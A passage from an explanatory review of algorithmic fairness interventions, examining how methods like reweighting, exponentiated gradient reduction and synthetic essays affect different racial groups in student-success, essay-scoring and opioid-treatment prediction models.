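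4. Repeat until neither player could gain much by changing strategy.

The method produces a collection of models and picks one at random for each prediction, so a student near the decision boundary could receive a different answer if a college ran the prediction again. Agarwal and colleagues allow this randomness because it makes better combinations of accuracy and fairness possible.

Suppose every wrong prediction carries a penalty of 1, and the current fairness adjustment subtracts 0.2 from the penalty for predicting success for anyone in the unprivileged pool. For a student with a 45% chance of finishing, predicting failure has an expected penalty of 0.45. Predicting success has an expected penalty of 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, so the model now predicts success. In effect, the adjustment lowers the pool's cutoff for predicting success from 50% to 40%.

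Lowering the selection threshold equally for all subgroups can help them by very different amounts. Suppose the threshold falls from 50% to 40%. If 15 out of 100 Hispanic students but only 8 out of 100 Black students have an estimated chance in that range, the Hispanic selection rate rises by 15 percentage points and the Black rate by 8. The threshold stops falling once the pool as a whole satisfies its constraint, even if one subgroup is still far behind.

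Agarwal and colleagues wrote their constraints for every value of the protected attribute, so a developer could give the method five racial groups. If the developer gives it two pools instead, it constrains only those pools. The method also allows some inequality. Defrance and colleagues note in their information sheet on a related method in AIF360 that the gap between two groups can be up to twice the tolerance the developer sets, because each group is compared with the overall rate and one group can be above it while the other is below. The method checks its constraints on the training data, so gaps among new students may be even larger.

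The original method handles predictions with two possible outcomes and usually enforces one fairness measure at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) aims to relax this restriction.

### The meta fair classifier

In 2018, Celis, Huang and colleagues proposed the meta fair classifier, another in-processing method. It is called "meta" because one procedure can handle many fairness measures. The developer chooses a measure and the lowest acceptable ratio between the worst-off and best-off groups' rates. If the ratio is 0.8 for selection rates, every group's rate must be at least 80% of the highest. Agarwal and colleagues quote the same threshold from US employment guidelines, where it is known as the four-fifths rule. Before any intervention, Gándara and colleagues' models fell well short of this threshold, with a Black selection rate that was 67%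 of the Asian rate.

A limit on a ratio is hard to optimise directly because both rates change as the model changes, so the method tries a series of fixed ranges instead. It might first look for the most accurate model that keeps every group's selection rate between 60% and 75%, then between 64% and 80%, and so on. Any model that stays within one of these ranges satisfies the ratio of 0.8. For each range, the method estimates students' chances of success and adds an adjustment that depends on group membership, much like the discount in the previous example. It then keeps the most accurate of the resulting models.

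With two pools, the ranges again apply only to the pools' rates. A pool of Black and Hispanic students could have a rate of 64% if both groups were at 64%, or if the groups were equal in size and one was at 54% and the other at 74%.

### What happened to each group

In the published article, the two in-processing methods generally reduced unfairness more than the two pre-processing methods, but none of the four removed it. The disparate impact remover helped Black students most and only partly reduced the advantage of Asian students. Exponentiated gradient reduction helped Hispanic students more than Black students. Both methods narrowed the gaps, but by different amounts for different groups.

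The earlier draft also describes effects in opposite directions. It summarises the changes for the two largest unprivileged groups, compared with everyone else, roughly as follows:

| | Black students | Hispanic students |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | No clear improvement | No clear improvement |
| Disparate impact remover | Less unfair | More unfair |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | No clear improvement | No clear improvement |
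| Meta fair classifier | More unfair on statistical parity and equalized odds | Less unfair on all four measures |

The last row shows what pooling can hide. In the pooled results, the meta fair classifier was the only one of the four interventions that worked even slightly. A college that looked only at those results would have picked it, even though it made two of the four measures worse for Black students.

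In the draft's results, the remover also had different effects within the privileged pool. The advantage of Asian students shrank, while that of White students grew on statistical parity and equal opportunity. The researchers explain that the gap in equal opportunity widened because fewer White students who finished were wrongly predicted to fail. Other groups could therefore have fallen further behind White students without receiving more wrong predictions than before.

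This matters for the rest of the table too, because "more unfair" means only that the gap between a group and everyone else grew. To show that an intervention *hurt* Hispanic or Black students, we would also need their own false negative and selection rates before and after it.

The two versions also reach different conclusions. According to the draft, whenever a method reduced unfairness for one group, it harmed another. The published article concludes that the methods generally show promise but do not eliminate the disparities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an intervention can affect groups in the same pool differently. It is weaker evidence that an intervention can help one group and hurt another, because the pattern for the remover differed between the versions.

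The arithmetic of pooling does not explain all these results well. Shared weights should have moved Hispanic students past the target and left Black students short of it, but in the draft reweighting made no clear difference to either group. A pooled repair of test scores should also have left Black students behind Hispanic students, but the remover helped Black students most. The remover changes many predictors, so its effect on a group depends on which of them the model relies on. Pooling better explains the results of exponentiated gradient reduction, which could have helped Hispanic students more if more of them were close to the cutoff, though the researchers did not test this.

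The draft also argues that, since reweighting the data to give successful Black and Hispanic students more weight did not help, their underrepresentation is not the main source of bias. It points to historical discrimination instead. Discrimination may well be why the groups' grades and completion rates differ, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because reweighting adds no new students and leaves every predictor unchanged. A model trained on ten times as many Black students might behave quite differently from one that counted the same few students more heavily.

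### Limits of the experiment

Colleges' admissions, costs and student support have changed since these students enrolled, so the gaps may be a different size for current students. The age of the data matters less for the finding that subgroups can respond differently to the same intervention.

Missing data are a more serious problem. Gándara and colleagues dropped students with incomplete records, which can remove a large part of a survey sample. When Anahideh and colleagues, whose team overlapped with theirs, kept only complete records, 1,235 of 5,521 students remained. They used a somewhat different set of variables, several of which were missing for many students. For example, data on student–teacher relationships were missing for 33% of students and data on student loans for 25%.

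About 24% of White students had complete records, compared with 17% of Black students, so dropping students with incomplete records also removed a larger share of Black students. The Black students who remained were more successful than those who had been dropped. In the test data, 68% of Black students with complete records had earned a degree. When the researchers filled in missing values instead of dropping students, the figure was 54%, and the models' statistical parity gaps for Black and Hispanic students were wider.

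One of Anahideh and colleagues' test sets, which excluded incomplete records, contained 175 White, 26 Asian, 19 Black and 17 Hispanic students. Only 13 of the Black students had finished, so a single changed prediction could move the group's false negative rate by almost 8 points. The group's false positive rate depended on the other six, so one changed prediction could move it by 17 points.

The draft of the 2024 article seems to have had the same problem. For one split, it reports that the model predicted success for 63% of Black students, with a false negative rate of 8% and a false positive rate of 0%. A group of 19 Black students would produce these figures if the model predicted success for 12 of the 13 who finished and none of the six who didn't. If it had predicted success for two of those six, the false positive rate would have been 33%.

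The draft also reports higher attainment rates than the published article for all five groups, including 62.8% rather than 55.9% for Black students. The two versions must therefore have used data from different students, which may partly explain why their results differ.

Running 30 splits shows how much the results vary. Gándara and colleagues found little variation for White students and much more for smaller groups. The draft describes the variation for students of more than one race as so large that the category may not be meaningful for this purpose, and notes that both in-processing methods made results less stable across splits. But the splits reuse the same students, each of whom is in the test set about six times on average. Averaging over more splits reduces the random variation that comes from how the sample is divided, but it cannot make up for having sampled few Black or Hispanic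 students.

The meta fair classifier's accuracy also needs explaining. It raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while the other methods reduced it by only 1% to 2%. According to the draft, the models averaged 78% accuracy without an intervention, so the gain would bring them to around 88% to 95%. Predicting success for every student would be right about 69% of the time in the published data.

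Fairness constraints normally lower accuracy. Kamiran and Calders show that even the best possible models lose some accuracy when discrimination is reduced, although the loss can be small at first because the earliest changes affect borderline cases. A constraint can occasionally improve predictions for new students by keeping a model from fitting quirks of its training data. But an accuracy gain of 10 points or more would be surprising, particularly since the baseline included four different types of model.

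A more ordinary explanation may be that the researchers scored the meta fair classifier on students in its training data or on different students from the baseline, or that information about the outcome leaked into its predictors. Any of these problems would also affect the results for each group, including the draft's clearest example of opposite effects, which comes from this method. Someone repeating the experiment should start by checking that all the methods used the same predictors and the same test students.

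The experiment also left out post-processing, such as setting a separate cutoff for each of the five groups. Separate cutoffs would directly change the selection rates or error rates that the researchers measured, and could probably have closed more of the gaps, at least among the students used to choose the cutoffs. However, the college would have to use each student's race when making the prediction. The results therefore apply to the four methods tested and are weak evidence of what fairness interventions can achieve in general.

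The experiment also did not include a version of each intervention that treated all five groups separately, so its results cannot separate the effect of pooling from the effects of the methods themselves, the predictors or the small samples. This comparison would be fairly simple to run for reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction, because the reweighting formula and Agarwal and colleagues' constraints both work for any number of groups. If Black and Hispanic students still benefited unequally when the algorithm had a separate target for each group, pooling could not be the whole explanation.

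## Other experiments with student data

Other researchers have varied who is in the training data and set separate cutoffs by race, neither of which the experiment on college students did. Some have changed how a model handles missing records or added records generated by another AI system. Their studies cover school mathematics, college completion and essay scoring.

### Changing the racial mix of the training data

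In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether collecting more data on a group helps when a model performs poorly for that group. They used two US datasets. One covered about 3,000 students at ten private middle schools, and the other covered more than 20,000 students at 940 high schools. Their models predicted whether a student would be in the top half in ninth-grade mathematics. They pooled White and Asian students into one group and Black, Hispanic and Native American students into another.

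In the high school data, a random forest predicted correctly for about 75% of students in each pool, but the mistakes differed between the pools. Among students who did well, it predicted a poor result for 37% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students and 21% of White and Asian students. Among students who did not do well, it predicted success for 18% of the first pool and 30% of the second.

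The researchers then trained eleven versions of the model, raising the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points while keeping the total number of records the same. With each step, the model predicted good outcomes less often for both pools. Across the whole range, false positive rates in the high school data fell from about 40% to 10%, and false negative rates rose from about 20% to 50%. In the middle school data, false positive rates fell from 45% to 25%, and false negative rates rose from 20% to 40%. Accuracy for either pool never varied by more than 5 points.

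Training on more data from Black, Hispanic and Native American students made the model slightly more accurate for them, but also more likely to underestimate those who would do well. These students made up about a third of the high school data, so a developer who balanced the data equally between them and White and Asian students would have raised their false negative rate. The gaps were smallest when the model was trained only on White and Asian students.

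The reason is that the pools had different base rates. In the high school data, 57% of White and Asian students were in the top half, compared with 38% of the other pool. If b is the base rate in the training data, then:

accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR)

Lowering the cutoff raises both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). It improves accuracy only if TPR rises by more than (1 − b) / b points for each extra point of FPR, where b is the base rate. The required rise is 0.75 points with a base rate of 57% and 1.63 points with a base rate of 38%, so the model ends up with a stricter cutoff when the base rate is lower.

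Jeong and colleagues plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff for each of the eleven models. The curves almost coincided, so the models had nearly the same trade-offs and differed mainly in where the cutoff fell. Changing the mix therefore had much the same effect as moving a single cutoff for everybody, and a gap between the pools remained at every mix. The study doesn't report separate results for Black, Hispanic and Native American students, who could have gained or lost by different amounts depending on how many of them were near the cutoff.

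The researchers also removed predictors from the high school model. They first removed the five that best predicted a student's race: first language, family income, one parent's marital status, and the other parent's education and occupation. Then they removed all the socioeconomic and parent-survey variables.

| | False negatives, White and Asian | False negatives, Black, Hispanic and Native American | Gap |
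|---|---|---|---|
| All predictors | 20.9% | 37.1% | 16.2 points |
| Without the five | 22.9% | 33.9% | 11.0 points |
| Without all socioeconomic and parent variables | 29.4% | 38.0% | 8.6 points |

The last row has the smallest gap, but only because the false negative rate rose a lot for White and Asian students. It also rose by almost a percentage point for the unprivileged pool, so on this measure the change was levelling down. However, students in the unprivileged pool who did not do well were more often predicted to succeed (23% of the time instead of 18%). Removing only the five predictors closed less of the gap but reduced wrong predictions of failure for Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

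Finally, the researchers compared five existing interventions. Only methods that used a student's race when making predictions brought the gaps close to zero. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method came closest, but it considerably reduced accuracy.

### Balancing the outcomes

Developers also rebalance data by outcome, for example when far more students finish than drop out. In *Assessing Disparities in Predictive Modeling Outcomes for College Student Success*, Nezami, Haghighat and colleagues (2024) mainly studied missing data, but they tried rebalancing after a reviewer asked about it. They used the same national survey as Gándara and colleagues, and about 70% of the students in their data had finished. They used SMOTE to create artificial records of non-finishers by blending similar real ones, so that the two outcomes were equally common in the training data.

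The table shows each group's gap with everyone else, in percentage points, for a support vector machine.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | More than one race | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, without SMOTE | +10.9 | −18.0 | −10.5 | −10.0 | +9.4 |
| Selection rate, with SMOTE | +8.8 | −29.6 | −9.3 | −3.3 | +13.6 |
| False negative rate, without | +1.3 | +7.1 | +3.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
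| False negative rate, with | +1.6 | +23.8 | +5.7 | −6.9 | −11.2 |
| False positive rate, without | +28.7 | −21.7 | −14.4 | −0.7 | +8.5 |
| False positive rate, with | +21.8 | −25.9 | −6.7 | +4.9 | +8.2 |

(The researchers label the middle pair "equal opportunity" without naming the rate, but their equalized odds figures only work out if it is the false negative rate.)

Nezami and colleagues describe the result as a marginal reduction in unfairness within specific subgroups. That description fits Asian and Hispanic students, whose gaps narrowed on two of the three measures. For students of more than one race, only the gap in selection rates narrowed. For Black students, all three gaps widened, and the gap in false negative rates more than tripled.

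Pooling the groups into privileged and unprivileged would have hidden most of this. Calculated with the group sizes from an earlier version of the study, the gap in selection rates between the two pools grew by only about 4 points. The gap between Black and Hispanic students, who would be in the same pool, grew from about 7 points to 18.

The cause may again be a shift in the cutoff. If 70% of students finish and a developer rebalances the data so that half do, a model that estimates probabilities well will predict success only for students whose real chance is above 70%, instead of 50%. Students between 50% and 70% are now predicted to fail. Black students would lose most if more of them were in that range, but the researchers did not look into this. Overall accuracy on the test data fell from 84% to 80%.

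This is a small test of one type of model. The earlier version had only about 60 Black finishers in its test data, so a 17-point change in their false negative rate would come from about ten students. That is more than one or two predictions, but someone should repeat the test on other samples before relying on the result.

Undersampling, which discards records of the more common outcome, can shrink the gap between groups while making predictions worse. In *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, Tang, Harvey and colleagues (2025) built 6,912 versions of a model that predicted whether first-year students at a public university would return the next autumn. About 98% of the students returned. In most versions with undersampling, the equalized odds gap between racial groups was 30 to 60 points smaller than in the other versions. But those versions were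 also far worse at distinguishing students who returned from those who left, and Tang and colleagues think the gap shrank because the predictions were poor for every group. They report a single gap for race, so readers can't see which groups were hurt most.

In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) also found that balancing the data did not always reduce bias. They were predicting which high school students were at risk of a low score in Advanced Placement statistics. Only about 25 of their 215 students were neither White nor Asian, too few to split into smaller groups.

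### Filling in missing records

The main study by Nezami and colleagues is the published version of the work by Anahideh and colleagues described earlier. The earlier version found that dropping students with incomplete records removed a larger share of Black students. Imputation instead fills the gaps with estimates, and Anahideh and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. The simplest uses the average of all students who have a value. Another uses the average of the most similar students. The third, multiple imputation, fills in the data several times to reflect the uncertainty and combines the results.

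The three methods gave nearly the same results, although the simplest might seem the most likely to harm smaller groups because two thirds of the students in its average are White. With each method, the gaps in selection rates were wider for Black and Hispanic students, but the gaps in equal opportunity hardly changed.

The counts from one pair of test sets suggest why:

| | Predicted to finish, complete records only | Predicted to finish, after imputation | Did finish, complete records only | Did finish, after imputation |
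|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 85% | 88% | 77% | 73% |
| Black | 79% | 68% | 68% | 54% |
| Hispanic | 82% | 71% | 76% | 62% |
| White | 83% | 82% | 73% | 72% |

Selection rates for Black and Hispanic students fell by about 11 points, but the share who actually finished fell even more, because imputation had brought less successful students back into the test data. Imputation seems mainly to have revealed a gap that dropping students with missing data had hidden. Researchers would have to test both models on the same students to find out whether imputation also makes predictions worse for any group.

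### Adding synthetic essays

Automated essay scorers learn from essays graded by people, and some groups contribute few of these essays. Researchers at the testing organisation ETS tried to fill this gap with essays written by OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, started with 12,875 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of US school essays scored from 1 to 6. White students had written 46% of them, Hispanic students 27%, Black students 17% and Asian students 4%. The researchers proceeded as follows:

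1. They showed GPT-4 or GPT-4o five essays with the same score by students from one racial group, without naming the group.
2. They asked the model to guess the group and then write new essays in the same style and at the same score.
3. They sorted the new essays by whether the guess was right.
4. They added the essays based on non-White students' writing to the real training essays and trained a small language model to score.

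Both models guessed right only about a third of the time. GPT-4 tended to answer "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", mostly regardless of the text they were given.

The next table shows how far the scorer's average was above the human average for each group, in standard deviations.

| Training data | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real essays only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
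| With GPT-4 essays, race guessed right | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, race guessed wrong | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| With GPT-4o essays, race guessed right | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| With GPT-4o essays, race guessed wrong | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Badola and colleagues conclude that the synthetic essays helped to reduce bias, but their experiment gives no good evidence that the essays made the scorer fairer between racial groups. The original scorer had been too generous to every group by almost the same amount. The synthetic essays corrected this shared error, bringing every group's average closer to the human one, but did not shrink the differences between groups. The largest gap was 0.03 with real essays, 0.03 or 0.04 with GPT-4 essays, and 0.06 or 0.07 with GPT-4o essays. These gaps are all small, and with only 98 Asian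 students in the validation data, they could easily be noise.

The scorer's agreement with human raters on individual essays changed little. The researchers measured it with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Adding GPT-4 essays with correct guesses raised kappa for Asian students from 0.81 to 0.83 but lowered it slightly for Black and Hispanic students. The best overall result, 0.833 compared with 0.826 for real essays alone, came from adding GPT-4o essays with wrong guesses. There were more of those essays, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven, but the result suggests that the improvement had little to do with imitating how a particular group writes.

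A companion study, *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It used the same two models to write essays at each score level, without any reference to race, and then trained a separate scorer for each of seven essay topics. Scorers trained only on real essays gave Asian and Pacific Islander students higher marks than human raters did. Adding synthetic essays reduced this difference on all seven topics, so fairer scoring meant lower scores for these students. On an essay about driverless cars, for example, the difference fell from more than 0.2 standard deviations to about 0.1. Each topic had only 15 to 43 Asian and Pacific Islander students in its test data, so the pattern across all seven topics is more convincing than the result on any one.

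The synthetic essays differed noticeably from real ones. In Badola and colleagues' data, real essays averaged between 366 and 463 words depending on the group, while most sets of GPT-4 essays averaged about 250 to 290. Zhang and colleagues found that synthetic essays had similar sentence structure to real ones but used longer and more sophisticated words. They also used scorers trained only on students' essays to grade the synthetic ones. With all the student essays in training, agreement between the scorer and the intended score ranged, depending on the topic, from 0.29 to 0.69 for GPT-4 essays and from 0.58 to 0.82 for GPT-4o essays. Agreement between the scorer and human raters on real essays was 0.77 to 0.89. Either the synthetic essays differed from students' writing in ways that affected the scorer's grades, or they did not deserve their intended scores. No human rater graded them,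 so it is hard to tell which.

### GPT-4o as the scorer

A teacher can also ask a chatbot for a score instead of training a scoring model. In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS gave GPT-4o 13,121 PERSUADE essays and the scoring guide that human raters had used, but no graded examples or information about students' race. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet that saw their unpublished draft, reported that GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, while human raters gave 3.7. For Asian American students, GPT-4o's average was about 1.1 points lower than the human raters' (3.2 versus 4.3). For White, Black and Hispanic students, it was about 0.9 points lower.

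Asian and White students, whom researchers often pool, fared differently here. If Asian students wrote 8% of the pool's essays, as in Badola and colleagues' data, the pooled loss would be 0.92 points, almost the same as for White students alone.

The extra loss may not have much to do with race, because GPT-4o tended not to give anyone high scores. Human raters awarded 732 sixes and GPT-4o awarded three. Asian American students had the highest human scores, so this tendency could lower their scores the most. The missing sixes made up less than 6% of the essays, too few to explain the whole difference, but GPT-4o also marked down other strong essays, giving a 3 to 1,221 essays that human raters had given a 5.

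A rough calculation supports this explanation. Measured from the minimum score of 1, the human average for all students was 2.7 points and GPT-4o's was 1.8, or two thirds as much. For Asian American students, the figures were 3.3 and 2.2, which is also two thirds. A scorer that cut every essay's points above the minimum by one third would therefore produce almost exactly the extra loss that ETS found for Asian American students.

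The same rule fits the scores of Black and Hispanic students less well. A reader who commented on the article calculated that GPT-4o's average was 73% of the human average for these two groups, 75% for Asian students and 77% for White students. A loss of 0.9 points would then imply a human average of about 3.3 for Black and Hispanic students, and shrinking by a third would lower that average by only about 0.8. The difference is small enough to come from rounding. Comparing students from different groups whose essays received the same human score would be a much better test.

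A later study, *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), did not find the extra loss. It tested GPT-4o on about 5,200 essays from another collection, this time giving the model a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that usually get it. GPT-4o's average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average, and the differences for other groups were small. GPT-4o gave no sixes at all, but human raters had given them to only about 0.6% of essays in this collection, so few essays could lose points that way. The sample essays may have fixed the problem, or the new collection may have had too few top essays for it to appear.

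GPT-4o might also respond to signs of a student's background in an essay. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked it to infer whether students were native English speakers and, separately, to score their essays. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. This could affect Asian American and Hispanic students in particular if more of them write in a second language, but Yang and colleagues did not analyse race.

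Other scorers have rated Asian writers too high. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that an older ETS system, e-rater, tended to inflate the scores of test takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. A scorer from a 2021 competition also gave Asian American students higher marks than human raters did, as did Zhang and colleagues' scorers before the researchers added synthetic essays. A correction that lowered Asian students' scores would have improved those systems but made GPT-4o's extra penalty worse. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a school that uses a newer model would need to measure the gaps again with its own instructions and students' essays.

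## Experiments in other fields: trade-offs, losses for all, and gains for all

The draft by Gándara and colleagues mostly described changes in gaps, which cannot show who gained or lost. Several experiments outside education also report each group's rates. In some, one group gained while another lost. In others, every group did worse on at least one measure. One simple change helped some groups without affecting the others. Most of these experiments compare two groups, or combine race with sex or age, so they provide less evidence about groups that researchers often pool, such as Black and Hispanic people.

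### Gains for one group and losses for another

Chen and colleagues applied eight interventions to five public datasets. Their models predicted whether people would earn more than $50,000, reoffend, have good credit, open a bank deposit or need health care. The researchers divided people by sex, race or age to create eight prediction problems, and used four types of model for each, which made 32 tasks. In another 12 tasks, they divided people by two attributes at once. They ran each intervention 20 times per task on random splits of the data, and counted a change only if it was statistically significant.

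Eight interventions and 32 tasks gave 256 combinations. The privileged group's selection rate fell in 133 of them (52%) and rose in 19. The unprivileged group's selection rate rose in 164 (64%) and fell in eight. True positive rates also fell for the privileged group in 51% of combinations and rose for the unprivileged group in 55%.

The average changes were fairly small and differed between interventions. The table gives the changes for four of the eight interventions, in percentage points. Adversarial debiasing trains a model to rely less on group membership, and equalized odds post-processing adjusts predictions after training. Fair-SMOTE balances the training data with synthetic records and removes labels that it identifies as biased.

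| | Selection rate, privileged | Selection rate, unprivileged | True positive rate, privileged | True positive rate, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| Fair-SMOTE | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |

Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's selection rate by more than four points for each point it added to the unprivileged group's rate. Fair-SMOTE raised the unprivileged group's rate by about two points for each point the privileged group lost. These ratios compare changes in rates, not numbers of people.

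Chen and colleagues call the pattern "zero-sum", which is too strong. The 52% and the 64% are separate counts, and both changes could have happened together in as few as 41 of the 256 combinations. The true number is probably well above that, because larger reductions in the gap tended to come with both larger losses for the privileged group and larger gains for the unprivileged group. But the total stays fixed in a zero-sum game, and MirrorFair, the intervention that most often helped the unprivileged group, raised the overall selection rate by an average of 2.3 points. The privileged group's losses therefore came from how the interventions work, not from a limit on the number of favourable predictions.

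The 20 runs reuse data from the same people, as Gándara and colleagues' 30 splits do, so a significant result mainly shows that a change was consistent within one dataset.

### Four groups instead of two

The 12 remaining tasks divided people into four groups, by sex and race or by sex and age. Chen and colleagues ranked the groups by how often their members had the favourable outcome in the training data. One intervention could not handle two attributes at once, which left seven interventions and 84 combinations of task and intervention.

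| Group | Selection rate rose | Selection rate fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 | 28 |
| Second | 23 | 25 | 36 |
| Third | 38 | 12 | 34 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 4 | 23 |

The results for the groups at the top and bottom of the ranking resemble those for two groups, but results for the groups in the middle are much harder to predict. The second group's selection rate changed significantly in 48 of the 84 combinations, but the increases and decreases nearly balance, so a reader who saw only the average could easily conclude that the interventions had little effect on this group.

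The effect on the second group depended heavily on the intervention. Adversarial debiasing lowered the group's selection rate in seven of the 12 tasks and raised it in two, while equalized odds post-processing lowered it in one and raised it in four. Adversarial debiasing was also the least reliable intervention for the least favoured group, whose selection rate it raised in four tasks and lowered in three. Developers who want to help the worst-off group therefore have good reason to avoid adversarial debiasing, but they could miss this if they looked only at gaps between groups.

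This is the closest the experiment comes to testing what happens inside a pool. But it still divides race into white and non-white, so it cannot show whether Black and Hispanic people fared differently from each other.

### Opioid treatment: who gets a false alarm

Medical predictions make it harder to say what counts as a gain. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) studied adults who received medication for opioid addiction at US outpatient clinics. Their data covered 366,825 treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019. One set of models predicted whether a patient would drop out early, and another whether a patient would stay more than 180 days.

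They compared Black and White patients and left out the other racial categories, which had too few people. Neither group combined several racial categories, so pooling can't explain any trade-off in the results.

They tested reweighting, exponentiated gradient reduction and a separate cutoff for each group. The next table shows the results for predicting early dropout with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and was the most accurate of their four model types. A "positive" is a prediction that the patient will drop out, so a false positive is a patient who was predicted to drop out but did not.

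| | False alarms, White | False alarms, Black | Dropouts flagged, White | Dropouts flagged, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.1% | 56.9% | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Reweighting | 33.7% | 36.9% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 49.9% | 54.2% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Separate cutoffs | 37.1% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 61.7% |

All three interventions cut the gap in false alarm rates between Black and White patients from 27 points to less than 5. Reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction look almost equally good by this measure, but they affected the two groups very differently. Reweighting lowered the rate for Black patients by 20 points and raised it for White patients by less than 4. Exponentiated gradient reduction lowered it for Black patients by less than 3 points and raised it for White patients by 20.

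Reweighting also made the model miss more of the Black patients who did drop out early, about 180 more in every 1,000. This change could help or harm Black patients, depending on how clinics respond to a flag. Wang and colleagues expect clinics to offer things like reminders, counselling or help with transport. If they do, a false alarm mostly wastes the clinic's time, while a patient the model misses may go without useful support. If a flag instead makes staff treat someone as unreliable, fewer flags could be an improvement.

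Removing race from the predictors, a simpler change, also worked fairly well. The false alarm rate fell from 56.9% to 47.5% for Black patients and rose from 30.1% to 31.9% for White patients, while overall performance hardly changed. A gap of nearly 16 points remained, probably because other predictors, such as age, employment and drug use, still carried information about race.

### More errors for both groups

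Some interventions in the same study narrowed the gap while making false positives more common for everyone. With logistic regression, separate cutoffs had this effect on predictions that a patient would stay for more than 180 days:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 38.9% | 24.6% | 39.3% |
| True positive rate | 24.8% | 60.5% | 45.6% | 60.9% |

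The gap in false positive rates almost disappeared, but only because both groups' rates rose and the White rate rose more. True positive rates also rose for both groups. Both cutoffs had become more lenient, so the model predicted that far more patients would stay, including many who left. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues say that separate cutoffs often worsen both true and false positive rates, but their detailed results show the true positive rates rising here.

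Accuracy, estimated roughly from these rates and the share of each group who stayed, fell from about 65% to 61% for White patients and from about 63% to 61% for Black patients. Both groups therefore had a higher true positive rate, but also a higher false positive rate and lower accuracy. The new model would probably be worse for both groups at a clinic that gives less attention to patients it expects to stay, because the clinic would overlook more of the people about to leave.

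The result was similar when the researchers used separate cutoffs with a neural network to predict early dropout. The false alarm rate rose from 57% to 67% for Black patients and from 29% to about 47% for White patients. The gap still shrank from 28 points to 20, which would look like progress in a fairness report that gave only the gap.

Wang and colleagues also divided patients by combinations of race, age and ethnicity. They report that the interventions generally lowered the average false positive rate across these smaller groups and narrowed the differences between them, which suggests that gains can extend beyond the groups named in the constraint. This finding is hard to reconcile with the results by race for exponentiated gradient reduction, which greatly increased false positives for White patients and barely reduced them for Black patients.

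### Levelling down in image and text models

Studies of image and text models have found losses more consistently. Chen and colleagues report that in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022), interventions on image models made performance worse for every group. The gap narrowed because the privileged group's performance fell the most. In *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023), which considered several attributes together, the interventions tested on image and text models harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off one.

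Chen and colleagues did not find this pattern in their tables of personal data. Drawing on the work of Zietlow and colleagues, they suggest that the difference arises because image models are often large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, even with a fairness constraint, but make more mistakes on new images.

A model that labels every training example correctly already satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds on the training data. Any gap between groups appears only when the model is applied to new people, and the constraint gives the algorithm no information about which of them the model will treat worse. The intervention can still disturb training, but there is no particular reason to expect this to help the group that needs help.

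When a model makes mistakes during training, the algorithm can measure which group has more of them and adjust predictions accordingly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models with an intervention still misclassified an average of 9% of the training examples. The effects on each group were also similar in training and testing. On the training data, the privileged group's selection rate fell in 144 of the 256 combinations, and the unprivileged group's rose in 169.

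The explanation is plausible, but comparing separate studies is a weak way to test it. Image and tabular experiments differ in their data, models and interventions, and perhaps in what the researchers measured. A better test would be to apply one intervention to models of increasing size on the same data, and check whether gains for the unprivileged group disappear as the training error approaches zero.

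### Changing predictions only for the unprivileged group

If most interventions raise the unprivileged group's rates and lower the privileged group's, a developer could use an intervention's predictions only for the unprivileged group. Chen and colleagues tried this with MirrorFairU, a new variant of MirrorFair. MirrorFair trains one model on the real data and another on an altered, "counterfactual" version, then blends their predictions. MirrorFairU uses the blended predictions for unprivileged people and the unmodified model's predictions for privileged people.

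Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, the variant gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and a lower rate in one. The unprivileged group's selection rates were statistically indistinguishable in 31 tasks. Accuracy was about the same in 28 tasks, better in two and worse in two.

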